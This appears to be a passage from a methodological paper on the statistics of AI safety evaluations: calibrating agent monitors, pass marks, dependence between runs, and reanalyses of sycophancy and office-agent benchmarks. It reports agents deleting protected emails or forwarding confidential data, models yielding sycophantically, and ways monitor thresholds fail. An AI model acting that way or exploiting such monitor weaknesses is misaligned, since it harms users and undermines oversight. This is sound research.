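Exchangeability fails when the harmless work in deployment differs from that in the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one and kept the old threshold, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. An updated model or a new set of tools therefore calls for new calibration runs. A change in how the agent misbehaves can ruin detection, but it does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, which covers only harmless transcripts.

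Even when the mix of tasks stays the same, the guarantee applies only to the average false alarm rate across that mix. At its 10% threshold, CURA flagged 7 of 65 successful runs involving several applications (10.8%), but none of the 41 involving image editing or the operating system. A team that uses the agent only for tasks involving several applications may therefore see more false alarms than the guarantee implies.

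Calibration runs that share tasks cause a less visible problem. Suppose a developer has 60 harmless transcripts, five from each of 12 tasks, and the runs of a task are so similar that they have the same largest score. The 60 transcripts then contain only 12 independent values. For a 5% target, the usual rule sets the threshold at the third largest of the 60 scores, which belongs to the highest-scoring task. A run of a new task exceeds this threshold with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. The high-confidence guarantee is affected more, because the chance that the true rate is above 5% should be less than 5% but is 0.95¹², or 54%.

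Adding tasks restores the average guarantee before the high-confidence one. With 200 transcripts from 40 such tasks, the average false-alarm rate is 2/41, or 4.9%, as intended, but under the high-confidence rule the true rate still has a 13% chance of exceeding 5%. The developer can instead choose one run per task at random. This leaves 40 independent transcripts, which is enough for the average guarantee but fewer than the 59 needed for the high-confidence one. Gao also counts only independent cases. One web-agent test had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, and even a 10% target needs 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

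Longer runs give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a threshold produces false alarms in 5% of 50-step runs, and risk does not differ between transcripts, it will produce them in about 18% of 200-step runs. This figure barely changes when false alarms bunch together within a run, because the calibration at 50 steps already includes that effect. If false alarms come mainly from a few unusual tasks, the rate may hardly rise with run length. The developer can calibrate on runs as long as those expected in deployment, or set a maximum length and require a new review beyond it.

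Ville's inequality would solve this problem if the likelihood ratio were exact, because its guarantee covers runs of any length. That guarantee does not extend to E-valuator's calibrated threshold. E-valuator reuses its last classifier once a run exceeds the longest length for which the training data contain both successes and failures, and even before that point it has few long runs to train the late classifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues took their calibration and test runs from the same collections, as did Schirmer and colleagues, so their experiments do not show how either method behaves when runs become longer.

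Within the calibrated range, a poor estimate of the ratio is less dangerous. It makes the monitor miss more failures, but the threshold still limits false alarms because the developer calibrated it on the same estimated ratio. A mislabelled calibration transcript can do more damage. With the minimum of 59 calibration transcripts, the threshold is the largest value from any of them, so one unsafe transcript labelled harmless can set it so high that the monitor almost never raises an alarm.

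## Pass marks: when dependence lets an unsafe system pass

In many evaluations, a developer or regulator decides whether to release a system by using a pass mark, a limit that the estimated risk must stay below. Under the usual rule, a system passes if the upper confidence bound on its unsafe rate is below the limit. With a valid 95% bound, a system whose true unsafe rate equals the limit should pass only 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate should pass less often.

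Suppose the agent in the running example passes if the upper bound on its rate of unsafe steps is below 2.5%. The agent was unsafe at 2% of its 10,000 steps. If we treat the steps as independent, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.2% and the agent passes. With the dependence assumed earlier, the steps carry about as much information as 480 independent ones, so the bound is 3.4% and the agent does not pass.

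The next table shows how often agents with different true rates would pass. An agent passes under the pooled bound if its estimated rate is below about 2.2%, and under the corrected bound if it is below about 1.3%.

| True unsafe rate | Pooled bound, if steps were independent | Pooled bound, with the assumed dependence | Corrected bound, with the assumed dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
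| 2% | 96% | 65% | 15% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 3% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

An agent with a true rate of 3% should pass about once in 200,000 evaluations, but with the pooled bound it passes about once in six. (These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when a few tasks produce most of the unsafe acts.)

However, the corrected bound passes an agent with an acceptable true rate of 2% only 15% of the time, because 40 tasks are too few to distinguish 2% from 2.5%. The pooled bound passes more acceptable agents only because it passes more agents of every kind.

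### Requiring proof that a system is unsafe

The opposite rule fails a system only if the lower confidence bound on its unsafe rate is above the limit. Ignoring dependence makes this bound too high, so the rule fails systems it should not. With the pooled lower bound, an agent with a true rate of 2% would fail about 12% of the time, when it should almost never fail.

Correcting the lower bound prevents most of these wrongful failures, but it also allows more unsafe systems to pass. An agent with a true rate of 4% fails 92% of the time with the pooled bound and only 64% with the corrected one. Under this rule, an evaluation is easier to pass the less it can detect, so a developer could get almost any agent approved by testing it on very few tasks. Under the usual rule, a smaller evaluation is harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

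Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether cutting off a grading program's internet access makes it reject correct code. Their lower-bound rule, fixed in advance, would support this hypothesis only if the rejection rate was at least 3%, the lower bound on that rate was above 1%, and the rejections came from at least five tasks. The grader rejected none of the 281 patches (proposed code changes), so the hypothesis failed. But Ding and colleagues write that the result "gives no safety assurance". Only 59 of the patches faced a changed configuration, and the other 222 could not have revealed a problem.

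Evaluators can use both bounds and allow a third outcome, "unresolved". *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until either the upper bound is at or below the limit (a pass) or the lower bound is above it (a failure). In the running example, the corrected bounds are 1.2% and 3.4%, so a limit of 2.5% leaves the agent unresolved. The institute then has to test more tasks or decide without a clear result. For a release decision, we think an unresolved agent should be treated as not having passed.

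### When no step is unsafe

Now suppose that none of the 10,000 steps is unsafe. If n observations are independent and each has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound depends heavily on what the evaluator counts.

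| Unit | Clean units | Upper bound | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 10,000 | 0.03% | The share of unsafe steps, if all steps are independent |
| Transcript | 200 | 1.5% | The share of new runs of these 40 tasks that contain an unsafe step |
| Task | 40 | 7.2% | The share of new tasks on which five runs would produce an unsafe step |

The transcript bound holds for these 40 tasks even if some are riskier than others. For a given average risk, differences between tasks make an all-clean record less likely, so the bound is conservative. It does not extend to new tasks, because five clean runs of one task may only show that that task is harmless.

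If steps are independent, the step bound and the transcript bound agree, because a 0.03% chance per step gives about a 1.5% chance of at least one unsafe step in 50. Without independence, a transcript with one unsafe step may be unsafe throughout, so the true share of unsafe steps could be as high as 1.5% on these tasks and 7.2% on new ones. The 7.2% figure is 240 times the step bound, and the agent would fail a 2.5% limit for new tasks even though none of its observed steps was unsafe. To pass without any assumption about how runs of the same task resemble each other, it would need 119 tasks with no unsafe steps.

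An evaluator who makes such an assumption can get a tighter bound. With the correlation found earlier for programming problems, which made the 200 transcripts worth about 50 independent ones, the bound would be roughly 5.8%. The evaluator has to base the assumption on other data, because a clean record has no variation from which to estimate the correlation.

Ding and colleagues found no rejections among 59 relevant patches from 25 tasks. They report an upper bound of 4.95% of patches if patches are independent, and 11.29% of tasks if tasks are independent. Another 13 patches could not be evaluated. Counting those as rejections raises the patch bound to 27.17%, so missing data can raise the bound more than dependence does. In a follow-up on 59 more tasks, two had a rejection, but a failed control on one of those two made the study inconclusive.

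*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) shows that whether a system passes can depend on which units are treated as independent. An external checker decided which outputs of a small language model to release. None of the 83 released outputs was wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.54% on the error rate, below the 5% limit set in advance. This calculation treats the releases as independent, although the paper acknowledges that those built from the same composition were not. No composition supplied more than four releases, so there were at least 21 compositions. If releases from the same composition always succeed or fail together, 21 compositions without an error give an upper bound of 13%, and 59 are needed for a bound below 5%.

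Evaluators should therefore choose the unit of counting when they set the limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) set a limit of 20% on an evaluator's rate of false detections and found none in 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. A finer count of 0 out of 54 gives an upper bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats this as descriptive and bases its verdict on the components.

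A rule that requires a clean record is easier to apply, but it can pass risky systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in exams of 100 episodes and allowed no safety aborts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes such an exam 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 5% of the time. These figures assume independent episodes. If the exam instead had five episodes in each of 20 scenes, and a skill always aborted in 3% of scenes and never in the others, its abort rate would still be 3%, but it would pass 54% of the time.

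Clean-record rules also fail many good systems. An agent that is unsafe on only 0.5% of tasks would fail a 119-task test 45% of the time. Allowing one unsafe task lowers that to 24%, but the test then needs 188 tasks to keep the same 2.5% limit. Similarly, in *CORE-RL* (2026), meeting a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence takes 45 independent episodes with no failures or 77 with one.

Even a large benchmark with no harmful outputs is weak evidence about very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers 520 independent prompts with no harmful output. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if it is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. If the prompts were instead dependent, with the design effect of 3.4 calculated earlier for paraphrased templates, the factor of 14 would fall to about 2.

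### A certificate for judge models

Judge models can have pass marks as well. Gan and colleagues asked how much human review of agent runs a judge can replace. Their judge scores each run by how likely the agent is to have completed its task. It rejects runs that score at or below a threshold as failures, and people review the rest. The error rate is the share of rejected runs in which the agent had succeeded. The goal is to reject as many runs as possible while being 95% confident that this rate is within a set limit.

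The usual certificate treats all runs as independent and computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate at each of 40 candidate thresholds. Picking the best of 40 thresholds gives 40 chances of a mistake, so each bound uses a confidence level of 99.875% instead of 95%.

Gan and colleagues applied this certificate to web tasks attempted by small agents, where runs of the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.80. With an error budget of 20%, the certificate let the judge decide 98% of the runs. They then resampled the 32 tasks 3,000 times and recalculated the error rate each time. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, although the certificate was supposed to guarantee at most 5%. With a 10% budget, the error rate exceeded the budget in 6.9% of the resamples. For every other combination of judge and collection, this happened in at most 3.2% of the resamples.

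Two simple corrections, adjusting for the design effect and using one run per task, both certified nothing at a 10% error budget, mainly because there were too few tasks. At a confidence level of 99.875%, that budget requires at least 64 independent rejected runs, all error-free. The collection of tool-use dialogues has 84 tasks, and with one run from each, the judge would reject only about 27. A team that fixed one threshold in advance would need only 29 error-free runs.

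Gan and colleagues propose a bootstrap over tasks instead:

1. Choose 40 candidate thresholds, spread across the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count the rejected runs and the wrongly rejected runs in every task.
3. Draw tasks with replacement, as many as the data contain. Divide the total number of wrong rejections by the total number of rejections.
4. Repeat the third step many times. Certify the threshold if the 99.875th percentile of these error rates is within the budget.
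5. Use the certified threshold that rejects the most runs. If there is none, leave every run to people.

At a 10% budget, this procedure certified 30% of runs on the tool-use dialogues, 59% on live websites and up to 84% on the simpler web tasks. It certified no runs on the larger code-repair collection, because hidden tests determined success there and the judge could barely tell good runs from bad ones.

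The researchers also simulated collections of 20 to 500 tasks with intraclass correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They ran 300 trials of each combination and measured the true error rate on 150,000 new runs. The task bootstrap exceeded its budget in at most 1% of trials, but the certificate that assumes independence never exceeded it. Three further simulations designed to break that certificate produced violations in at most 0.3% of trials.

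The simulations check the judge's long-run error rate, whereas the 17.5% comes from the resampling check, which measures how often the error rate in a batch of 32 tasks would go over the budget. A batch can go over even when the long-run rate is within the budget, so the two results are compatible. The task bootstrap passes the resampling check almost automatically because it uses nearly the same check to choose its threshold. The 17.5% is a good reason to expect uneven results from batch to batch, but it doesn't prove that the usual certificate's guarantee about the long-run rate failed.

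Tasks that were not used to choose the threshold provide better evidence for the task bootstrap. On those tasks, its error rate with a 10% budget was between 0.8% and 3.7%.

The procedure still has no guarantee for a finite number of tasks, because it relies on the bootstrap becoming accurate as the number of tasks grows. With few tasks it can fail badly, because a bootstrap of error-free data always gives an upper bound of zero. This probably explains why the procedure certified 62% of the smallest collection, which has 21 runs of seven tasks. Gan and colleagues disregard that result because they had not validated the method below 20 tasks. A team using the method should set a minimum number of tasks as well as an error budget.

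### Looking at the results more than once

A confidence bound is normally valid only if the evaluator decides in advance how much data to collect. If the evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once the system passes, each check gives the system another chance to pass by luck. For example, if a test at the 5% level is repeated on all the data so far after each of five equal batches of independent data, it rejects a true hypothesis about 14% of the time.

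Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 episodes and recalculated the usual 95% intervals after every episode. The intervals contained the true values at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Intervals from an anytime-valid confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks, contained them at every check in 99.5%. At the final check, these intervals were wider on average than the usual ones.

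The same problem arises when a team checks whether its judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a judge repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. When the judge had not changed, a standard z-test on recent scores, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. An anytime-valid test raised one in 3% of streams on both. A conventional change detector calibrated on extra data also kept false alarms low, but it missed most cases where a real update made the judge slightly more lenient. The anytime-valid test caught 97% of these cases on the first dataset and 83% on the second.

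Suppose the limit is that 2.5% of runs contain an unsafe act. In one simple anytime-valid pass rule, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.995/0.975, or about 1.0205, after every clean run and by 0.005/0.025, or 0.2, after every unsafe one. The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20. The score is a likelihood ratio that compares a true rate of 0.5% with one of 2.5%. If the true rate is 2.5% or higher and runs are independent, the score cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

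A perfect record reaches 20 after 148 runs, whereas a test whose size is fixed in advance needs 119. Each unsafe run adds about 80 to the number of clean runs needed. Other anytime-valid methods can need many more runs. The interval in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* does not narrow when unsafe results are rare, and with the same limit and 95% confidence it would need about 5,000 clean samples.

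A test that lets the evaluator stop at any time still needs independent runs. Its guarantee requires that, if the overall unsafe rate is at least 2.5%, the next run also has at least a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, whatever happened in earlier runs. Repeated runs of one task violate this. Suppose 3% of tasks always provoke an unsafe act and the others never do, and the evaluator runs each task five times in a row. After one clean run of a task, the other four are certain to be clean, but the score rises as if each were new evidence. The score reaches 20 if the first 30 tasks are all clean, which happens 40% of the time, so an agent above the limit passes eight times as often as the guarantee allows.

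The remedy is to update the score once per task. A system with a perfect record then needs 148 tasks to pass. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) applies the same principle to regressions by counting clusters instead of rows. Ameur and colleagues state that their guarantee covers one unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks, but not clustered tasks, updates to the agent, or tasks drawn without replacement from a small benchmark. *CELEUS* (2026), a method that stops testing once its interval is narrow enough, also requires the model to be fixed before the tasks are drawn.

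Retaking an evaluation is another form of repeated looking. Suppose an agent's true rate equals the limit and its developer can try three times, with fresh tasks each time. The agent has a 14% chance of passing at least once with a valid bound, and a 74% chance with the pooled bound in the running example.

### More tasks, more runs or longer runs

An evaluator can reduce the risk of a wrong decision by planning the test around the largest source of variation. Suppose the institute can run 20,000 steps instead of 10,000. The table compares four ways to use them, with the same assumed variance shares as before.

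| Design | Standard error of a 2% rate | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% passes | Bound on the share of risky new tasks after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 40 tasks, 5 runs, 50 steps | 0.64 points | 77% | 7.2% |
| Longer runs: 40 tasks, 5 runs, 100 steps | 0.61 points | 81% | 7.2% |
| More runs: 40 tasks, 10 runs, 50 steps | 0.57 points | 87% | 7.2% |
| More tasks: 80 tasks, 5 runs, 50 steps | 0.45 points | 98% | 3.7% |
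| One run each: 400 tasks, 1 run, 50 steps | 0.32 points | over 99% | 0.7% |

Longer runs help least because steps in the same run share that run's level of risk. They are still necessary if the agent will work for longer in deployment than in the test runs, since behaviour that first appears at step 80 cannot be observed in a 50-step run.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives a similar comparison for 400 runs. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But the paper's formula for confidence intervals gives both designs the same precision, because it divides by the total number of runs.

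To allow for the higher cost of new tasks, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task by minimising the variance for a fixed total cost:

R = √[(variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)].

In the running example, the first ratio is about 3.3, so five runs per task are best if a new task costs about 7.6 times as much as a run. For the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, the ratio was 0.28, and five runs were best only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. Even if problems were ten times cheaper than that, five runs would widen the interval by only 9% compared with the best design.

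Evaluators can estimate the variances from a small pilot. In the same study, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 in its pilot and therefore resampled whole tasks for all its confidence intervals.

Repeats are more valuable when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's average score over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. One run per task can give a good estimate but cannot show whether the other four runs would have had the same result, so a valid interval has to stay wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and repeated 220 randomly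 chosen tasks. When the repeats mostly agreed with the first runs, the interval could be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval from this design was narrower on average than the interval from 1,100 runs chosen at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

An evaluator who runs only part of a benchmark to save money can't rely on a standard fraction. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks are needed to match the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents is better. The partial test had to keep each kind of wrong verdict to at most 5%, leave no more than a quarter of comparisons unresolved, and include tasks from every group, such as every code repository. Meeting these requirements took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified,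 a set of software repair tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of repair tasks, 95% was not enough.

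## Reports that claimed too much certainty, and reports that did not

A report is overconfident if it states more certainty than its design supports for the claim it makes. An error bar that is wide enough for a claim about another round of the same tasks can be far too small for a claim about new tasks, as with GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*. A rate published without an interval comes with no stated certainty, so it can't be overconfident in this sense, although readers may take it as exact.

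The best evidence that a report was overconfident is a reanalysis that applies a sounder method to the same data and finds less certainty. A report that describes dependent observations and a method that ignores the dependence is weaker evidence. Its error bars are unreliable, but we don't know how far off they are, and sometimes not even whether they are too wide or too narrow. If a report gives no method, we can only suspect a problem.

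### Sixty-five findings in one set of chats

Schessl's study of 202 chatbot conversations is the clearest reanalysis. Of its 113 comparisons of a metric with a label, 67 were significant in a pooled test, and 65 of those remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for multiple testing. Only 35 of the 65 also passed the combined rule described earlier (Bartlett's formula and the whole-conversation bootstrap), so 30 (46.2%) failed.

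That share depends on how the data are analyzed. Several metrics have no defined value in the first turns of a conversation. Treating those turns as missing gives 46.2%, while keeping the placeholder values gives 36.1% (30 failures out of 83). Schessl chose the first treatment after seeing initial results, and reports both. Leaving out one user at a time, with a slightly different version of the procedure, gives shares from 43.3% to 67.5%. It is safer to say that roughly a third to two thirds of the pooled findings failed than to give an exact percentage.

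An association that fails the corrected test may still be real, because that test has less power than the pooled test appears to have. For example, the whole-conversation bootstrap gave an interval of 0.018 to 0.078 for the correlation between one per-turn score and the manipulation label, which implies a standard error of about 0.015. With that precision, a true correlation of 0.03 would be significant only about half the time. Most of the correlations that failed were this weak. Of the ten pooled-significant correlations of at least 0.1 in absolute value, nine survived. Schessl therefore describes the share that failed as a disagreement between two procedures, not as the share of findings that are false.

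A report can also be right that an association exists but overstate how precisely it was measured. Smoothing that per-turn score raised its correlation with the label from 0.048 to 0.093. The pooled interval for the smoothed score runs from 0.074 to 0.111, and the bootstrap interval from 0.047 to 0.137. Both exclude zero, so this result is counted as a success in the failure share, but the pooled interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

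For the manipulation label, the autocorrelation of the metric alone did not show which findings were doubtful. When Schessl sorted the tests by the autocorrelation of each metric, exactly half of the findings failed in both the higher and the lower group. Grouping the same tests by family of metrics did show a difference, with 65.0% failing in the more persistent families and 28.6% in the less persistent ones, but these families mix metrics of different kinds.

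In a separate check, Schessl computed correlations within single conversations, 10,363 in all, and found that 1,231 were nominally significant. Shuffling the labels within each conversation produced 510 on average, so the real data seemed to contain 2.4 times as many as expected by chance. But a permutation test that shuffles single steps doesn't account for persistence, because it destroys the order of the labels. When Schessl instead shifted the whole label series along, wrapping its end round to the start, chance alone produced 1,004. The real data therefore contained only 1.23 times as many as expected by chance, and about two thirds of the apparent excess came from persistence.

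When Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages to leave only the correlation within conversations, 19 of the 35 surviving correlations shrank to less than half their pooled size and two changed sign. Most of the 35 therefore mainly describe how conversations differ from one another. A developer who wants to know which turn of a conversation is manipulative needs the correlation within conversations.

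### Did the surviving findings replicate?

Schessl had set aside 50 conversations before annotating them. In the other 152, 56 tests were significant when pooled, and 35 of those remained significant after correction. A finding counted as replicated if it had the same direction in the 50 set aside and was significant there after correction.

| New conversations | Findings that had passed the correction | Findings that had passed only the pooled test |
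|---|---|---|
| 36 that no earlier analysis had touched | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| All 50, including 14 from a pilot | 13 of 35 (37.1%) | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |

The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but the evidence is modest. The 56 tests share conversations, labels and related metrics, so a significance test that treated them as 56 independent trials would repeat the mistake under study. Schessl reports no p-value for the difference. The analysis was also not blind, because Schessl chose the final treatment of missing values after seeing the first results from the set-aside conversations.

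The smaller sample explains much of the low replication rate of 28.6%. With 36 conversations instead of 152, standard errors are about twice as large. An association that only just reached significance the first time, and whose measured size was exactly right, would reach significance again in about one of six attempts with the smaller sample. The two groups did similarly on the easier test of keeping the same sign, which 32 of the 35 corrected findings and 18 of the 21 pooled-only findings passed. This is another reason not to treat the pooled-only findings as false. They may be real but small, or they may partly reflect the habits of the four users who supplied both sets of conversations.

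Six hypotheses that Schessl wrote down in advance did about as well. Two were confirmed in the 36 untouched conversations and two in the full 50, and all the estimates had the predicted sign.

### Why 46% is not a general rate

Schessl ran the same procedure on three public collections of human conversation, and a similar one on the AnnoMI counselling demonstrations, where whole videos were the independent units.

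| Collection | Independent units | Lag-1 autocorrelation of labels | Passed the pooled screen | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 202 conversations | 0.16 to 0.35 | 65 | 30 (46.2%) |
| AnnoMI | 119 videos | 0.03 to 0.21 | 21 | 4 (19.0%) |
| DailyDialog | 2,000 dialogues | −0.35 and 0.03 | 23 | 0 |
| MELD | 1,015 dialogues | 0.00 | 11 | 0 |
| Switchboard | 1,150 calls | −0.31 and −0.04 | 19 | 1 (5.3%) |

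The failure share is low where labels do not persist and where there are a thousand or more conversations. Both conditions should lower it. When labels do not persist, Bartlett's correction changes little. With so many conversations, a real association is often far enough from the significance threshold that even a much wider interval excludes zero. The table can't show how much each condition contributes, because the collections also differ in their metrics and in whether the unit is a single utterance or a message with its reply.

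Pooled intervals can be wrong even when the failure share is zero. The AnnoMI intervals were typically 1.7 times too narrow by the video-level standard, yet 17 of 21 findings still held. Conversations are not always the right unit to resample, either. In Switchboard, 303 of the 439 speakers take part in more than one call, so resampling calls may also give intervals that are too narrow.

These results suggest that we should worry about a safety evaluation when unsafe behaviour persists or varies between tasks, and when there are few tasks. Both conditions are common with agents. But the 46% figure can't be used to work out which findings in a published list of turn-level findings are true.

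### How the number travelled

In an earlier version of the same study, from April 2026, Schessl reported that 42% of the pooled findings failed, and the title said that 42% of turn-level findings "may be spurious". That version described the corpus as having five users and reported that corrected findings replicated at 57%, against 30% for pooled-only ones. The current version describes four users and reports a failure rate of 46.2%, with replication rates of 28.6% for corrected findings and 9.5% for pooled-only ones. It avoids calling the failures spurious.

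tianpan.co's *The Eval That Scored Every Turn and Missed the Whole Conversation*, a blog post for developers, repeated the older figure as an estimate for turn-level findings in conversation analysis generally. The post keeps the "may", and the generalisation was already in the paper's title. Still, a reader of the post would not learn that the figure came from one corpus of chats by a handful of German speakers, or that a finding can fail the corrected test and be true. A share of disagreements in one data set had become an error rate for a field.

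The survey attached to the study changed even more. The first version reported that of about 30 recent papers, only four addressed dependence over time and 26 did not correct for it. The current version sorts 30 entries differently:

- 20 are out of scope, because they report benchmark scores or other totals and run no pooled turn-level tests.
- 5 run such tests without handling dependence.
- 4 handle it partially.
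- 1 averages each person's data before testing, which handles it.

So five of the ten entries where the problem could arise did not account for it. That is a much weaker claim than 26 out of 30, and Schessl does not offer it as a rate for the field either. The entries are a convenience sample, some classifications are borderline, and the identity of one entry is uncertain.

### A search for papers that pool turns

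Schessl also ran a larger, mostly automatic search in September 2026. It covered 69,717 entries in the main archive of computational linguistics papers, together with preprints and conference submissions. Of these, 443 records matched the keywords, and 256 of those had a full text to scan. A program flagged 208 texts that had words about turns or utterances within 300 characters of words about statistical inference. Ten of the 208 also contained vocabulary about dependence. Schessl read these ten and found two outside studies that dealt with dependence statistically.

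The search found two studies that follow good practice. Yubo Li, Krishnan and Padman analysed the time until a model contradicts itself, with standard errors clustered by conversation. Wu and colleagues, in the study of stock recommendations mentioned earlier, averaged each transcript before testing. The search does not support dividing 2 by 208 to conclude that 1% of the field gets this right. Schessl read only some of the flagged papers, so nobody knows how many of the 208 run pooled tests. A paper might average each conversation before testing and never use any of the search terms. The 443 records also contain duplicates and come down to 302 distinct titles.

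One of the papers that ignored dependence introduced ASAP, a 2023 system by Ye, Hu and Yilmaz that predicts a user's satisfaction using a process in which past turns influence later ones. The paper compared ASAP with other systems using a paired t-test that pools the turns and assumes they are independent, even though the model does not.

### SycEval and its 15,345 responses

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest pooled test in the audit. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of independent reasoning. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1,000 questions in mathematics and medicine, challenged the answers with eight rebuttals per question and model, and analysed 15,345 responses. Their z-tests, chi-square tests and binomial intervals all assume independent observations.

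The responses are plainly related, though not as steps in one long conversation. According to *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, the rebuttals come in four strengths, from plain contradiction to a made-up citation, and each strength repeats the previous one and adds something. Each test uses a single rebuttal, so the dependence comes mainly from the shared question. A model that gives way on a question under a mild challenge will probably also give way when the same challenge comes with a citation.

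Fanous and colleagues report that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases, with a 95% interval of 77.2% to 79.8%. By our calculation, that width fits about 3,800 independent observations, a quarter of 15,345. They seem to have counted each chain of four rebuttals once, which removes the dependence within a chain, but chains about the same question may still be dependent. With three models and two chains per model, each question has at most six chains. If those six always agreed, the interval would be √6 times as wide, from about 75% to 82%, and the conclusion that sycophancy persists would still hold.

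The comparison between rebuttal strengths looks equally safe. Fanous and colleagues report Z = 6.59 for the finding that simple rebuttals led to the most changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Each question has at most six responses at each strength, so even if they all agreed, Z would fall only to about 2.7. A paired analysis might give a larger Z, because every strength was used on the same questions and differences between questions partly cancel.

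SycEval's stated method doesn't match its design, but no reanalysis shows an inflated conclusion, and rough bounds suggest the main conclusions would hold. A more serious question is what its sycophancy rate means. As *FIGS* points out, SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, including a model correcting its own mistake after a fair challenge. The overall rate of 58.19% includes those corrections, and no standard error, clustered or otherwise, would reveal this.

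### What laboratories put on their charts

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that 16% ran statistical tests. The other 84% usually contain no statistical claims to check for overconfidence.

Arawjo objects that when AI laboratories do print error bars, the bars are sometimes unlabelled or show only one standard error. Under ideal conditions, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value 68% of the time, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval is overconfident. Dependence makes this overconfidence worse. If the standard error comes from a pooled formula and the design effect is 4, the bar contains the true value 38% of the time. At the design effect of 21 in our running example, coverage is 17%.

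Arawjo also discusses the phrase "bootstrap sampling within problems", which means resampling only the attempts at a fixed list of problems. This method suits claims about that list but not about new problems. In the running example, it would give a standard error of about 0.40 percentage points instead of 0.64, and the gap would be far larger for an agent as consistent as GPT-6 Astra. With one attempt per problem, it gives a standard error of zero, since every resample contains the same attempt. But a careful reader can tell from the phrase what was resampled and work out which claim the error bars support, which isn't possible when the bars are unlabelled.

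When a laboratory publishes two safety rates without explaining its statistical method, the size of the gap is often the best guide to whether the difference is real. Suppose a developer reports that a new model misbehaved in 3% of test scenarios and its predecessor in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the developer would need about 5,300 independent scenarios per model, or somewhat fewer with a paired analysis. Agent evaluations seldom have thousands of unrelated scenarios, so we would treat the two rates as equal, and not rank the models, until the developer says more. If the predecessor's rate was 40%, about 20 scenarios per model would be enough, and the choice of method would hardly matter. A reader could not identify an error by the developer in either case.

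### ClawsBench: tasks as the unit

*ClawsBench* shows how much a good choice of unit can matter. It tested office agents on 44 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. The agent could do harm in 24 of the tasks, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. Each of 33 combinations of model and software attempted every task five times, which produced 7,224 usable runs.

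The researchers found an intraclass correlation of 0.48 in a pilot with 30 repeats of 40 tasks, so they averaged the five runs of each task and resampled tasks. The table gives the share of runs on the 24 safety tasks in which the agent, with full instructions and tool guides, did something harmful.

| Model | Unsafe runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 0% to 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% to 19% |
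| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 3% to 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 8% to 40% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 10% to 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 11% to 35% |

These are older models, but the statistical lesson still holds. Opus was unsafe in 23% of about 120 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 7%. By our calculation, a pooled test of that difference gives p of about 0.0004, which would remain significant after Holm's adjustment for the 45 comparisons. The researchers instead compared the models task by task, and no difference between any two models remained significant after the adjustment. With 24 tasks, even a gap of 16 percentage points may be due to a few tasks on which one model happens to behave unsafely.

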